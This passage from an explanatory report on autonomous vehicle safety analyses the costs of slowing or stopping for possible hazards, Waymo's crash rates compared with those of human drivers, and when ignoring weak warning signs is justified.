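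For a car on a freeway, the cost of reacting depends mainly on how much speed it loses. Suppose the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes equally hard. The gap between the cars shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the reaction time:

- Slowing from 70 to 55 mph shortens the gap by 6.7 m/s × 1.5 s ≈ 10 metres.
- Stopping from 70 mph shortens it by 31.3 m/s × 1.5 s ≈ 47 metres.

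A driver following one second behind another car at 70 mph has a gap of about 31 metres. That is more than enough if the car ahead slows, but the driver will hit that car if it stops. This may be why the Tesla inquiry found no collisions.

Slowing also gives the software time to gather more evidence. A car 150 metres from a doubtful object reaches it in 4.8 seconds at 70 mph and in 7.5 seconds at 45 mph. Other partial responses work in a similar way:

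| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Limit if the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A few seconds, and a smaller gap behind | Not enough for deep water or a blocked lane |
| Widen margins: more space around the car, or a larger gap between a market maker's buying and selling prices | A slower trip, or fewer trades | Does not help if the path itself is wrong |
| Place smaller orders | The sale takes longer, and the price may move meanwhile | Still adds to the selling |
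| Ask a person | Staff time | The answer may be late or wrong |
| Stop | Ranges from a short wait to a serious crash | Prevents most further harm if the system can stop safely |

Stopping is safest when nobody else depends on the system to keep going. A car that has already stopped after hitting someone can wait at little risk, and so can an AI agent that has not yet run a command. Stopping is dangerous in a freeway lane, where the drivers behind expect the car to keep moving, and an airliner in flight cannot stop at all.

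Danger can also arise when many systems stop for the same reason, as trading firms' programs did on 6 May 2010. Testing one car or one program at a time will not reveal this danger. The 2015 halts suggest that designers also need to plan how a system will restart, or it may stop again as soon as it resumes.

### Waymo's crash rates and human drivers

The Waymo incidents in earlier sections were a small part of a good overall record. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on its safety website. Through June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The human rates come from police reports and mileage in the same areas, weighted towards the places where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raised the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the roughly one-third that people never report to the police.

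The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US motor insurers, made a more independent comparison using crashes from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates.

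| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference | Compared by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | Waymo |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | Waymo |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | Waymo |
| Likely to be reported to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | IIHS |

IIHS put the reduction in injury crashes at 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's figure for a longer period, so Waymo's choice of method is unlikely to have produced the result. But IIHS relied on the companies' own crash reports and on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily, and its results varied by city. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers. The human average also includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so it is a lower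 standard than attentive driving.

Rear-end crashes fell least. Waymo had 88 with injuries against 169 expected from human drivers, a reduction of 48 percent, whereas injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 percent. Unnecessary braking may explain part of the gap. But the data don't separate crashes by which car was in front, and a careful driver can do little about being hit from behind, so rear-end crashes would likely fall less than intersection crashes even without false alarms.

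The comparison leaves out much of what went wrong in 2026. It covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a reliable rate. It counts only crashes in which the Waymo made contact, so it would miss a collision between two other cars swerving around a stopped Waymo. It also leaves out cases where a Waymo illegally passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything.

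Even if the comparison covered freeways, a real danger could hardly affect the average. If each of the 24 closed-lane incidents had a 1 in 100 chance of seriously injuring a worker, the expected number of serious injuries would be 0.24. Waymo's whole record includes about three crashes with serious injury or death, so the total would rise by about 8 percent, too little to detect.

### When ignoring weak signs is the right policy

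A defender of these systems could say that ignoring weak signs is right on average, since most of them are false and the overall record is good. The first part of that defence can be tested with invented numbers. Suppose a real danger does 10,000 points of harm if the system ignores it. Stopping prevents all of that harm but loses 20 points each time, and slowing briefly prevents half of it and loses 1 point.

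| Response | Average gain per alarm if 1 in 1,000 is true | Average gain per alarm if half are true |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0 | 0 |
| Slow briefly | 5 − 1 = 4 | 2,500 − 1 = 2,499 |
| Stop | 10 − 20 = −10 | 5,000 − 20 = 4,980 |

When true alarms are very rare, ignoring alarms is better than stopping for them but worse than slowing down. Ignoring them is therefore justified only if the danger is rare, stopping has serious drawbacks and no milder response would help. Water too deep to drive through nearly meets the last condition, because slowing down alone does not prevent the harm, though slowing down and then checking again would.

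Repeated incidents undermine the assumption that the danger is rare. If a danger occurs once in ten million miles, a fleet that drives ten million miles has about a 1 in 270 chance of meeting it five times or more. A company that counts five should conclude that its estimate was wrong. This reasoning applies only to separate events, and seven cars that enter the same closure on one day are closer to one event than to seven.

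School buses and freeway closures are common enough that a car detecting signs of either is likely to be right. After several similar incidents, the company also knows which sign its software handles badly and can give that sign more weight without making the car react to every odd object.

Waymo could correctly object that a growing fleet will have more incidents even if its software improves, which is why it prefers rates to counts. The most useful rate here would be the share of closures that its cars handled properly, which Waymo has not published. If its cars had encountered 100,000 closures and entered 24, the failure rate would be about 1 in 4,000. Whether that is low enough would depend on how easily Waymo could reduce it.

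The overall crash record is a stronger argument against withdrawing the cars altogether. In Austin, Waymo had 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.25 for human drivers. If the cars stopped running at school hours, as the school district asked, and human drivers took over a million miles of those trips, there would be 2.7 more injury crashes at these rates. Some of the trips would not take place, and taxi drivers may differ from the average driver, but injury crashes would probably still increase.

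The same argument does not justify leaving a known fault in place, because Waymo can restrict one function and keep the rest of the service. The choice is then between the same cars with and without the restriction, and the average for human drivers is little help in making it. California's freeway ban was this kind of restriction, because it still let Waymo operate on surface streets, where its record is strong.
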